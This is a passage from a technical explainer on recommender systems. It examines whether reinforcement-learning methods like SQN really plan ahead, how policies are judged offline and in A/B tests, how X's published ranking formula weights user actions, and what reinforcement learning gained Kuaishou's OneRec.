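Two training objectives can produce similar scores for different reasons, so this experiment doesn't prove that SQN works by counting past events. It also doesn't explain why remembering the count would help a model choose the next item. The EVAL results are more direct evidence about planning. Removing the search for a better policy barely lowered scores with any of the four backbones on RetailRocket, so SQN's gains there do not depend on that search. They could still depend partly on predicting future rewards, which EVAL also does.

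### How much do Q-values and the discount factor matter?

Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison in their paper on value-penalised Q-learning, testing four ways of using the same kind of network. Ranking items by Q-value alone did worst on both datasets. Ordinary next-item training did better, and adding the Q-learning loss without using the Q-values for anything else did better still. The best results came from also multiplying the next-item loss by the Q-values, as SAC does.

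The poor result for ranking by Q may be due to inaccurate Q-values, but accurate ones could also produce it, because a good long-term policy can score badly on this test. The comparison does show that the published scores don't come from recommending the items with the highest estimated long-term value.

The gain from multiplying by Q could come from accounting for long-term value, or simply from giving purchases more influence over training, since a logged purchase has an immediate reward five times that of a click. Gao and colleagues' results for SAC on Yoochoose fit the second, simpler explanation. With Caser, HR@20 rose from 0.661 to 0.689 for purchases and fell from 0.461 to 0.451 for clicks. On RetailRocket both scores rose, so a shift towards purchases can't be the whole explanation there. Setting the discount factor to zero would help to separate the two effects, because the weights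 would then reflect only immediate rewards.

When Li and colleagues varied MCRL's discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards, HR@5 changed by less than 3% for both clicks and purchases with GRU4Rec on RetailRocket. They present this as a sign that the method is robust. But MCRL's gain over next-item training in the same setting was much larger, from 0.461 to 0.597 for purchases. If that gain came from taking later rewards into account, changing their weight should have made more difference. Most of the gain probably comes from something else, such as the reward and next-state predictors, which don't use the discount factor.

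### Comparison with well-tuned models

Rajapakse and Jannach (2025), in *Reassessing the Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems for Sequential Recommendation*, tested whether SQN's gains would hold in a comparison with stronger models. They first re-ran Labarca and colleagues' code, with some repairs. Most of the results were within 5% of the published ones, and SQN again improved on its backbones. They then split the data differently, tuned every model and added several competing models.

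One competitor was the official version of GRU4Rec. Xin and colleagues and Labarca and colleagues used code for this network that leaves out several of the original training techniques. Another competitor was a nearest-neighbour method, which finds recorded sessions that share items with the current one and recommends items from them. The simplest version uses no neural network and weights every item in the session equally. The table gives HR@10 for purchases.

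| Model | RetailRocket | Yoochoose |
|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec, version used in the SQN papers | 0.216 | 0.357 |
| The same with SQN | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| SASRec, version used in the SQN papers | 0.689 | 0.411 |
| The same with SQN | 0.695 | 0.407 |
| Official GRU4Rec | 0.806 | 0.476 |
| Simple nearest-neighbour method | 0.455 | 0.739 |

On RetailRocket, SQN raised the score of the weaker version of GRU4Rec by 0.069, while the official version scored 0.590 more without any reinforcement learning. SQN made almost no difference to SASRec on either dataset. On Yoochoose, the nearest-neighbour method beat every neural network by a wide margin, although it did much worse on RetailRocket. A high score on this test therefore doesn't require planning ahead.

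These scores can't be compared with those in earlier papers, because Rajapakse and Jannach changed the test in several ways. Xin and colleagues divided sessions into training and test sets at random, so their models could learn from sessions later than the ones they were tested on. Rajapakse and Jannach trained on earlier sessions and tested on the latest ones. They also gave each model the first item of a session, whereas the SQN papers included in the test predictions of that item from an empty history.

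Labarca and colleagues also report splitting their data by time. But in *Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, Rajapakse (2026) notes that their shared test set contains the same sessions as Xin and colleagues' random one. Inquiries to Labarca and colleagues did not resolve the discrepancy. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the comparison between SQN and history length, since both used the same data, but it makes the absolute scores harder to interpret.

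Scores depended heavily on whether the final model was also trained on the validation sessions, which researchers set aside to choose a model's settings. The SQN papers left them out of the final training, whereas Rajapakse and Jannach added them back. When the data are split by time, the validation sessions are the most recent ones before the test, so leaving them out means training on older behaviour. On Yoochoose clicks, SASRec with SQN had an HR@20 of 0.560 with these sessions and 0.310 without them. This choice is unrelated to reinforcement learning, but it affected the score far more than SQN did.

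The two studies also tuned their models differently. Xin and colleagues fixed the length of the item vectors for all models, while Rajapakse and Jannach tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and dataset. For SQN and EVAL, these settings included the discount factor. Its best value ranged from 0 to 0.7 across two test procedures, three datasets and two backbones. In two of these twelve cases it was 0, so the Q head predicted only the immediate reward. A random search can settle on a value partly by chance, but one would expect higher values if looking further ahead reliably improved the score.

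Rajapakse and Jannach did not attach SQN to the official GRU4Rec, so Q-learning might still improve a strong model too. In a second procedure that used only clicks, SQN still improved the weaker GRU4Rec on all three datasets, but it raised SASRec's HR@10 on Yoochoose only from 0.595 to 0.596.

### Could planning still help live users?

These studies mostly concern SQN and related methods, and they evaluate these methods by next-item prediction. That test cannot detect the benefits of planning, so the results do not show that there are none. Labarca and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the potential long-term benefits of reinforcement learning, and Rajapakse makes the same point in the thesis.

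A simulator does let a recommendation affect what follows. In *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained simulated users on four datasets of film ratings and gave each user 40 recommendations in a row. A greedy model, which always recommended the film with the highest predicted immediate rating, earned the highest average rating on three datasets. On the fourth it scored 4.680, against 4.689 for the best reinforcement-learning method. Giving more weight to future rewards gradually lowered the total rating.

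To test whether planning could help, Lee and colleagues used the simulator to search for good sequences of films, keeping the ten most promising at each step. Greedy choices achieved between 98.4% and 99.8% of the reward found by this search. The search may have missed better sequences, since it kept only ten at a time and there were thousands of films. Still, planning seems to have had little benefit with these simulated users. The original data contain only ratings, with no record of whether a recommendation kept someone on the service, so the simulator could not learn such effects.

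Rajapakse reports a similar result from a simulator in which each user belongs to a group with fixed tastes. A small network that predicted only the next rating averaged 4.417 over 25 recommendations on Netflix data, compared with 4.407 for a Decision Transformer. With fixed tastes, a recommendation can reveal what a user likes but can't change it, so there is little to gain from planning ahead.

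Planning matters much more if a bad recommendation can drive a user away. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two categories of content. Users stay until they get a recommendation they dislike. The first type likes category A 95% of the time, and the second type likes it only 10% of the time. For category B, the figures are 79% and 81%. A greedy system recommends B, because the average user is more likely to enjoy it (80% against 52.5%). Users then enjoy an average of 4.01 recommendations before leaving. If the system always recommends A, the average is 9.55.

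The same paper proves that a greedy policy can be worse than the best one by any factor, which mirrors Labarca and colleagues' theorem. Either approach can look arbitrarily bad, depending on whether the score counts correct next items or total reward. The example also shows that a higher total can hide a loss for some users. Always recommending A raises the average number of recommendations the first type enjoys from 3.8 to 19, but lowers the second type's average from 4.3 to 0.1, because those users, who make up half the total, leave almost at once.

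More recent work has begun to measure total reward instead of next-item accuracy. Matveev and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a like ten tracks later about a third of its full weight. Their policy had a higher estimated reward per session than models trained to predict either the next track or the next track with positive feedback, and its accuracy on ordinary retrieval tests remained competitive. The reward was estimated from recorded data, which is weaker evidence than a live trial. The most direct test would be to run the same recommender on live users with the discount factor at zero and then above zero, keeping everything else the same.

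## How can a policy be evaluated before and after release?

Live tests are costly and may expose users to a worse policy, so teams usually screen a new policy on recorded data first. Some also try it in a simulator before releasing it to a small share of users.

### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data that another policy produced. The basic method, inverse propensity scoring (IPS), uses the same importance weights that YouTube used in training. With π as the new policy and β as the logging policy, the estimated reward per recommendation is

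(1/N) × sum over the N logged recommendations of [π(a | s) / β(a | s)] × r.

Suppose the camping shop's old policy recommended a tent with probability 0.5, a mat with 0.25, a stove with 0.2 and a lantern with 0.05. The new policy would recommend them with probabilities 0.25, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.2, in the same order. The log holds four recommendations, and here a click earns a reward of 1.

| Logged recommendation | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Reward | Weight × reward |
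|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, clicked | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tent, ignored | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mat, clicked | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lantern, ignored | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 2.5/4 = 0.625 clicks per recommendation, compared with 0.5 for the old policy. IPS is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. If the visitor had clicked on the lantern, the estimate would have been 1.625 clicks per recommendation, an impossible rate.

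Capping the weights limits these swings. With a cap of 2, a click on the lantern would have raised the estimate only to 1.125. But capping also biases the estimate. The new policy would show lanterns 20% of the time, but a capped weight counts them as if it showed them 10% of the time, so the estimate misses half of the reward from lanterns.

Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. The weights average 1 in the long run, but these four add up to 7 because the log happens to over-represent items that the new policy favours. The estimate becomes 2.5/7 = 0.36, or 0.93 with a click on the lantern, and it can never exceed the highest reward in the log. This method is also biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

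The doubly robust estimate starts from a user model. Suppose the model predicts clicks on 50% of tents, 60% of mats, 40% of stoves and 30% of lanterns. Averaging these with the new policy's probabilities gives 0.505. Researchers call this the direct method. It varies little from sample to sample but inherits every error in the model. The doubly robust estimate therefore adds the model's average weighted error on the logged records:

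(0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3) / 4 = −0.1.

The result is 0.405. If the logging probabilities are correct, the correction removes the model's bias on average. A good model also reduces the variance, because its errors are smaller than the rewards, but a poor one may not.

In *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, Jeunen (2025) compared these methods in simulations. The direct method did best when the logs were small and the policies differed greatly. With about a million records, it gave a biased estimate with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. Jeunen also combined self-normalised IPS, the doubly robust estimate and a version of IPS that subtracts a constant from every reward. On data from one campaign at the fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, the combined estimate had a confidence interval 47% as wide as that of the best single method. The conditions were favourable because the shop had recommended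 items at random and recorded the probabilities. The gains were smaller on the shop's other campaigns.

### Where reweighting breaks down

All the weighted estimates need the logging probabilities, which are missing from the RetailRocket and Yoochoose logs. Researchers who estimate these probabilities must assume that the old system treated similar histories alike.

As in training, the weights can't make up for items that the old policy never showed. Suppose the new policy devoted a fifth of its recommendations to a kayak that the shop had never recommended. IPS would count those recommendations as earning nothing, while self-normalised IPS would in effect count them as earning as much as the new policy's other recommendations. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* suggests measuring how much of the new policy's behaviour the log covers, and evaluating the policy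 only on the covered items. The paper acknowledges that there is no settled way to measure coverage when a model has to generalise across histories.

Whole sessions are much harder to evaluate than single recommendations because the weights multiply. Suppose the old policy chose between two items at random at each of 10 steps, and the new one would always choose the first. On average, only one session in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout, and that session counts 1,024 times. A log of 100,000 sessions would contain about 98 matches. If the sessions had 20 steps, the log would probably contain none. Dropping or capping some of the weights makes the estimate more stable, but it no longer measures the full effect of following the new policy for the whole session.

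A policy also looks better than it is if a team evaluates it with the weights used to train it. Suppose the visitor had clicked on the lantern. A policy trained to maximise the IPS estimate on the four records would always recommend lanterns. That one click would have a weight of 20, and the estimate would be five clicks per recommendation. Fresh records would reveal that this was luck, but they would not reveal an error in the logging probabilities. If the old policy really showed lanterns 10% of the time instead of 5%, lantern clicks would get twice the correct weight in both training and evaluation, even with fresh records. Using several different estimators may reduce this problem, but no one has found a way to remove it.

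### Simulators as judges

A simulator can generate any session, so it needs no importance weights, but its results depend on what its designers assumed about users. It therefore helps to know which conclusions hold when those assumptions change. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) ran 11 recommenders in six simulated environments with different rules for how users choose and whether their tastes change.

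In all six, recommenders with better offline accuracy tended to earn higher ratings from simulated users. Beyond a certain point, though, further gains in accuracy barely raised the ratings. The offline data were also unusually clean, because the researchers drew the rated items at random instead of letting an old recommender select them.

Other conclusions depended on the set-up. The ranking of the recommenders changed with the amount of data available at the start. Random exploration improved one algorithm and harmed another. Recommending a wider range of items was associated with higher ratings in one environment but not in another. A recommender that showed everyone the most popular items did no better than chance when users' tastes were fixed. It did much better when seeing a topic made users like that topic more, because the recommender had shifted their preferences towards the items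 it showed.

Krauth and colleagues conclude that success in a simulator doesn't establish success with real users, but that failure is strong evidence against a method. The conclusion about failure doesn't apply to methods that plan ahead when the simulated users have fixed tastes, because planning ahead has little benefit there.

### Randomised live tests

An A/B test assigns users to the old or the new recommender at random, so the two groups differ only by chance in everything else. The difference between their average outcomes estimates the effect of the change. Its 95% confidence interval is

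difference ± 1.96 × √(σ²_A / n_A + σ²_B / n_B),

where n is the number of users in a group and σ is the standard deviation of their outcomes. Over many tests, about 95% of such intervals contain the true difference.

Suppose users watch an average of 40 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 60. The margin of error is 0.53 minutes (1.3% of the average) with 100,000 users in each group, and 0.17 minutes (0.4%) with a million in each. YouTube's gains from its REINFORCE recommender were all below 1%, so a test with 100,000 users per group could easily have missed them.

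Teams can narrow an A/B test's confidence interval by predicting each user's outcome from behaviour before the test and subtracting the prediction. If the prediction correlates at 0.7 with the outcome, the variance falls by 49%, which is about as good as doubling the number of users. *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* (Jeunen, 2026) proves that this adjustment is a form of the doubly robust estimate, with the random assignment of users serving as the logging policy.

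### When the groups affect each other

The calculation above assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which group other users are in. Recommenders often violate this assumption because both versions learn from a shared pool of data.

Suppose the camping shop tests two versions of its recommender. One always shows the item with the best record so far, while the other sometimes tries something new. The second version's experiments reveal that visitors like lanterns, but the failed ones lower its score. The first version then recommends lanterns too, and it wins the test because its score includes no failed experiments. If the shop adopts the first version for everyone, the recommender will no longer try new items, so the shop won't find out which others visitors would like.

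Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, proved that shared data can reverse the result of a test in this way when the worse algorithm explores too little, but not when it explores too much. Companies usually move users to a new system in stages, and the paper proposes checking overall performance as they do so. If performance falls as the apparent winner gets more users, the test has probably picked the wrong one. These results cover bandit algorithms, not full reinforcement learning.

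*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of this effect on a real platform. It studied a test that promoted recently published content in some countries. Among the other countries, those whose viewing overlapped most with the treated ones also watched more of this content. We would expect this if training data had leaked between the groups, but it is only a correlation. Training each version on its own group's data would prevent the leak, but both would then have less data, which might reduce one version's performance more than the other's. Assigning whole countries or clusters of similar users reduces the leak but widens the confidence interval.

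Tests on creators have a further problem because creators compete for the same viewers. If a platform promotes half its creators in a test, they may gain views only by taking them from the other half. The test would then show a large benefit that would disappear if the platform promoted everyone. A common remedy is to divide both creators and viewers into groups and show viewers only the creators in their own group.

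Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured how much this remedy reduces engagement at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They used the same recommendation policy in every group, so any difference came from the design of the test. With 10% of viewers in a group, cutting the available creators from 70% to 10% lowered viewing time for new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In a group with 2% of viewers and creators, the loss was 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but tests of this kind are usually meant to measure how new content performs. Shen and colleagues also showed that if a few items suit each viewer far better than the rest, removing a given share of creators lowers engagement by about the same proportion however large the catalogue is.

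### Slow effects and stand-in measures

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The platforms typically run tests for three days to three months, but they care about results over quarters or years. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size.

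A one-week test can easily miss a slow loss of users. Suppose half of all users open an app on a given day, and a new policy will eventually reduce that number by 1%. If the effect builds up exponentially with a half-life of 30 days, only 15% of it will have appeared by the seventh day, when the share of users opening the app will have fallen from 50% to 49.925%. Even with a million users in each group, the margin of error is about 0.14 percentage points, nearly twice the drop.

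A short test can also show the opposite of a policy's long-term effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe how Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's level after three months.

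Most of the experts think that such reversals are rare outside a few areas, including content quality and pricing, and that published accounts exaggerate them because reversals are interesting. They may be right, but platforms run few long tests, and a test that stops after two weeks can't reveal a reversal. Content quality is also where one would most expect a policy trained on clicks to do harm.

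Long-term outcomes are slow to measure, so teams use short-term measures as stand-ins. The simplest is the same outcome measured early, such as daily use in the first week instead of after six months. A surrogate index combines several early measures to predict the long-term outcome. It is valid only if those measures capture every way the change affects that outcome.

Teams can fit such a prediction to ordinary user records, but people with more free time both click more now and stay longer, so clicks will appear to cause retention even if they don't. In a 21-month test of advertising at the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary records often gave inaccurate estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes in the wrong direction. The experts therefore prefer stand-ins based on past experiments. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses a company's old A/B tests to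 find the weighted combination of early measures that best supports decisions about new tests. Few platforms have run enough long tests to use this approach well.

A team can validate a stand-in by applying it to the early data from completed tests and comparing its predictions with the later results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports such a check at Netflix. Decisions based on predictions from the first two weeks matched those based on two months of data about 95% of the time. The two-month data supported 79% of the changes that the predictions supported, but the predictions supported only 65% of the changes that the two-month data supported.

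Together, the three figures imply that only about one change in ten was worth adopting. A rule of never adopting anything would therefore have agreed with the two-month data about 90% of the time, which makes the 95% less impressive than it sounds. Two months is also too short to detect a reversal like Facebook's. *PROXIMA* (2026) also checks for groups of users for whom the stand-in fails even though it works on average.

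### Do offline scores predict live results?

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested this at the German online shop OTTO. They trained one model that could put more weight on predicting clicks or on predicting orders, then gave each of five groups of users a different setting for two weeks. The groups saw about 26.5 million recommendations in total.

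The offline score for clicks was Recall@20, equivalent here to the hit ratio HR@20. A 1% increase in this score was associated with a 0.9% increase in the live click rate but a 0.2% decrease in orders per click (95% interval 0.04% to 0.37%). Sales still rose because the extra clicks outweighed the drop in orders per click. The best predictor of orders per click was the share of correctly predicted clicks that had led to an order in the test data.

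Next-item prediction can therefore forecast immediate clicks well, at least among versions of one model. The experiment doesn't show that the score would rank different kinds of models correctly, and it didn't measure whether customers came back.

### Combining logs with live tests

Recent work uses the policies' probabilities to get more out of the data from an A/B test. If both versions would have shown a visitor the same tent, the visitor's response adds noise to the comparison but no information about which version is better. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, therefore multiply each reward by

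(π_A − π_B) / (π_A + π_B),

where π_A and π_B are the probabilities that the two policies give to the item shown. They average the results within each group and add the two averages. An item that both policies show equally often gets a weight of zero. If policy A shows it 60% of the time and policy B 20%, it gets a weight of 0.5.

In simulated A/B tests with the KuaiRec data, the ordinary comparison of averages needed 350 to 400 records to limit wrong choices between policies to 5%, while the new method needed 100 to 200. In an earlier trial with two similar policies, the ordinary comparison chose the worse one 27.5% of the time, while inverse propensity scoring (IPS) did so 9.1% of the time, using only one policy's log. IPS scored both policies on the same records, so a lucky sample raised both estimates and had less effect on the difference between them.

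*Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) extends the idea to ranked lists and unequal groups. In one simulation, assigning 81% of users to the policy that explored more widely reduced the variance by 18% compared with an even split. All these tests were synthetic, and both methods require the exact probabilities.

Both methods also treat each recommendation as a separate decision, which is a serious limitation for policies that plan ahead. For example, version A might bore its users so much that they ignore even a tent that both versions would recommend. This is a real effect of version A, but the formula leaves it out because it gives the tent a weight of zero. Comparing each user's total outcomes is noisier but includes such effects.

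| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy evaluation | The immediate reward of a policy similar to the old one, if the logging probabilities are known | The value of items never shown, or a reliable total over long sessions |
| Simulator | How a policy performs under stated assumptions about users | Whether real users fit those assumptions |
| Short A/B test | The effect on behaviour during the test, if the groups don't affect each other | A slow loss or gain of users |
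| Stand-in measure | The likely direction of later effects, for changes like those in past tests | The later effects of an unusual change |
| Long A/B test | The effect on how many users stay, over the length of the test | Whether users are better off, unless the team also measures that |

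## What do deployed systems optimise, and what has reinforcement learning gained them?

Most platforms keep their ranking formulas secret. The main exception is X, formerly Twitter, which published code for its "For You" feed in January 2026 but left out the weights it puts on different user actions (PPC Land, 2026). X added the working weights on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026). X's formula combines engagement signals into a single number, and doing so is also the first step in building a reward for reinforcement learning.

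### How X scores a post

For each candidate post, a Transformer network reads the user's past engagement and predicts how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions. The description that X (2026) published in May lists 15, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click and following the author. Four of them are unwelcome: marking the post "not interested", and blocking, muting or reporting. X then computes

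score = sum over the actions of weight × P(action),

with negative weights for unwelcome actions. The August version makes about sixty predictions, according to a blog analysis of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

The table scores two posts for the same user, a photo of a campsite and an attack on people who light campfires. It uses invented probabilities and the published weights from August. The weight for "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows the releases, and the others come from the blog analysis.

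| Action | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Attack: chance | Attack: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 5% | 0.250 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.3% | −0.130 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.03% | −0.070 |
| Total | | | 0.05 | | 0.11 |

The attack ranks higher because its predicted replies outweigh everything else, even though the user is less likely to like it and three times as likely to report it. If the predicted chance of a report were 0.1% instead of 0.03%, the attack's score would be negative and it would rank below the photo.

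According to the blog analysis, the weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act on a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. Some users were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to affect the ranking at all.

This is prediction followed by weighting, not reinforcement learning. The network learns to predict actions, and people at X set the weight on each prediction. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw the same distinction and note that the weight on a reply fell from 13.5 in the 2023 code to 5 in August 2026. At the old weight, the attack would have scored 0.675 points for predicted replies instead of 0.25. The formula has no discount factor and no term for what the user does after seeing the post. In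 decision-process terms, it behaves like a policy with γ = 0 and the weighted sum as its reward.

X also adjusts the scores with hand-written rules. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third post keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. X may also lift one post from a small account to about fifteenth place, which gives the system some evidence about posts it would otherwise not show.

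The formula keeps changing. By early December the weight on "not interested" had reached −55.72, according to Mick, but the weight on a like had risen proportionally more, to 0.708. One "not interested" was therefore worth about 79 likes, down from about 86 in August.

Mick also found labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's code, the reply label removes predicted replies from the post's score. Mick could not confirm that this rule is active, because one switch is missing from the public code. The rule makes sense as a response to authors who have learned that the formula rewards predicted replies. They can raise the predicted chance of a reply by pushing people to respond, without starting a conversation that anyone values.

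Outsiders can't be sure that X runs the code it has published. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the 2025 release and found 13 places where working code depended on models, services, lists or settings that X had not published. It also noted that X's live system could override the 75% factor for unfollowed accounts. The August release is 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, and an X executive said that people outside the company can run the ranker, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The new release fills many of the gaps, but being able to run the published ranker doesn't prove that X uses the same one.

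### Recommenders that write out item codes

Kuaishou has gone further and uses reinforcement learning in its main video feeds. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the system. Like the generative recommenders discussed earlier, OneRec writes out a video's code token by token. It replaces a chain of separate models that first retrieved a broad set of videos and then ranked a shrinking list.

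To make the codes, a network turns each video's caption, speech, on-screen text and images into a set of vectors. A contrastive loss pulls together the vectors of videos that appeal to the same users. The system then groups all the videos into clusters, and each video's cluster number becomes its first token. It subtracts the cluster's centre from the video's vectors, clusters what is left to get the second token, and repeats this for the third. The first token might separate outdoor videos from cookery, and the later ones might narrow the topic to small tents. What the model learns about one video also applies to others with similar codes, which helps with new uploads.

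OneRec first learns by next-item prediction on videos that Kuaishou's older system had shown. The team recognised that this alone would tie the model to the older system's choices, so in the reinforcement-learning stage the model generates its own candidates, 512 for each user in a 1% sample, and a separate reward model scores them. The reward model can score candidates that no user has watched, so its scores are only predictions of engagement.

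The reward model outputs a single preference score, or P-Score. The team wanted to avoid adding up predictions with hand-set weights, as X does, because such weights are hard to tune and ignore differences between users. The P-Score network instead produces one number p between 0 and 1 and learns from all the recorded actions at once. Its loss is

sum over the actions of w × [−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

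where y is 1 if the user took the action and 0 otherwise, and w is a weight that the team adjusts.

This is closer to X's formula than it looks. For a given user and video, the value of p that minimises the expected loss is the weighted average of the true action probabilities. If a user has a 50% chance of watching a video for a long time and a 4% chance of liking it, and both actions have a weight of 1, the best p is 0.27. A perfectly trained P-Score would therefore be a weighted sum of these probabilities, with the same weights for every user, divided by the total of those weights. A real, imperfect network may combine the evidence better than separate predictions would, but people still decide how much a like counts relative to a minute watched.

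### One group of four candidates

OneRec trains on these scores with a modified version of GRPO, which compares each candidate's score with its group's average. Suppose the model generates four videos for a user and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.255. Each video's advantage is its score minus 0.5, divided by 0.255.

| Candidate | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
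|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
| C | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.57 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Training makes C more probable and A and B less probable. D has the second-highest reward, but training doesn't directly change its probability because that reward is exactly the group average. If C's probability has risen from 2% to 2.2%, the ratio of new to old is 1.1 and C contributes 1.1 × 1.57 = 1.73. If the ratio is capped at 1.2, this group stops directly raising C's probability once it reaches 2.4%. OneRec's modification also limits the ratio for bad candidates.

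The method doesn't need a value function because it compares each candidate's reward with the others'. But this comparison ignores how good the candidates are overall. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.05 would give the same advantages, so the model learns to prefer the best of four poor videos as strongly as the best of four good ones.

OneRec also doesn't sum rewards over later steps. The reward model scores each candidate once, regardless of what the user watches afterwards. OneRec's reinforcement learning therefore optimises one recommendation at a time, as X's formula does. Any long-term goal has to be built into the reward, so OneRec's live results can't settle whether planning ahead helps.

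### What OneRec gained

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the OneRec team first used a simple reward, the predicted chance that the user would view the video. They ran live tests with the model generating 32, 128 or 512 candidates per request. The table gives the changes relative to Kuaishou's older system. App stay time, which the team treats as one of its most important measures, is the total time people spend in the app.

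| Candidates | Reinforcement learning | Watch time | App stay time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
| 32 | Yes | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
| 128 | No | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | Yes | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | No | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | Yes | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

Reinforcement learning added 0.49 percentage points of app stay time with 32 candidates, but only 0.09 with 512. The second figure is just under the 0.1% that Kuaishou counts as statistically significant, and watch time with 512 candidates was lower than without reinforcement learning. Generating more candidates thus achieved much of what reinforcement learning did. The OneRec team presents this as a gain in efficiency, because a model trained with reinforcement learning needs fewer candidates to do well. Needing fewer candidates is a real saving,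 but it is a different benefit from finding better videos.

Most of the fall in videos viewed isn't due to reinforcement learning. With 128 candidates, views were already down 12.75% without it. Users were watching fewer videos for longer, and with reinforcement learning the average viewing lasted about 24% longer than under the older system. The team warned that more watch time does not necessarily mean better recommendations, citing the fall in views as one reason.

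Next they used the P-Score as the reward. Compared with OneRec without this reward, app stay time rose by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. Watch time rose by 0.21% and 0.71% respectively, and the number of videos viewed by 0.17% and 0.35%. These figures are the best estimate of what the company gained from reinforcement learning in this system.

The headline gains of 0.54% and 1.24% in app stay time are for the complete system, which also used the reward model to select among the generated videos. Without this selection, the model matched the older system on app stay time (+0.01% and +0.06%), but likes fell by 2.0% and 2.6%. Selecting with the reward model therefore contributed more than training on it did, although the two comparisons come from different tests. Matching the older system was still valuable because the new one cost about a tenth as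 much to operate.

### When the reward went up and the app didn't benefit

In another test, the team compared training on candidates from the original model with training on candidates from the continually updated one. Using the updated model raised the predicted view rate by 5.6%, from 0.226 to 0.239. Stay time in the live app barely changed, going from 1.51% to 1.56% above the older system's. In both versions, the number of videos viewed was more than 13% below the older system's.

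The OneRec team attributes the small live gain to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking". This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The gain in watch time over the older system rose from 5.35% to 6.19%, so part of the improvement in the reward was real. Users may have spent more of the same visit watching videos. In that case, the reward was a poor measure of what the company wanted, but the policy had not exploited errors in the reward model.

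The team also ran into two plainer failures. In the first, more than half of the codes that the model generated after reinforcement learning belonged to no video. With 8,192 clusters at each level, three tokens can form about 550 billion codes, while Kuaishou has billions of videos. Lowering the probability of bad candidates had also lowered that of many valid tokens, until the model barely distinguished them from invalid ones. An extra reward for valid codes raised the share of valid ones to 95% and app stay time by 0.13%. When the team applied this reward only to the five most probable codes, those soon became valid while the rest got worse again. Choosing five at random avoided this.

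The other failure was that OneRec, left unfiltered, showed many more videos from content farms, which recycle and clip other people's material. The team multiplied the reward for such videos by a factor below 1 whenever their share exceeded a target. This cut their exposure by 9.6% without lowering watch time or app stay time. The engagement-based reward did not itself penalise these videos, so the fix depended on someone noticing the problem and being able to identify them.

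### Learning from users' own responses

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives reward hacking as a reason to change the method. A policy can exploit errors in a reward model, just as it can in a simulator. By then OneRec was serving a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, so the team could train it on how people responded to the videos it had shown them.

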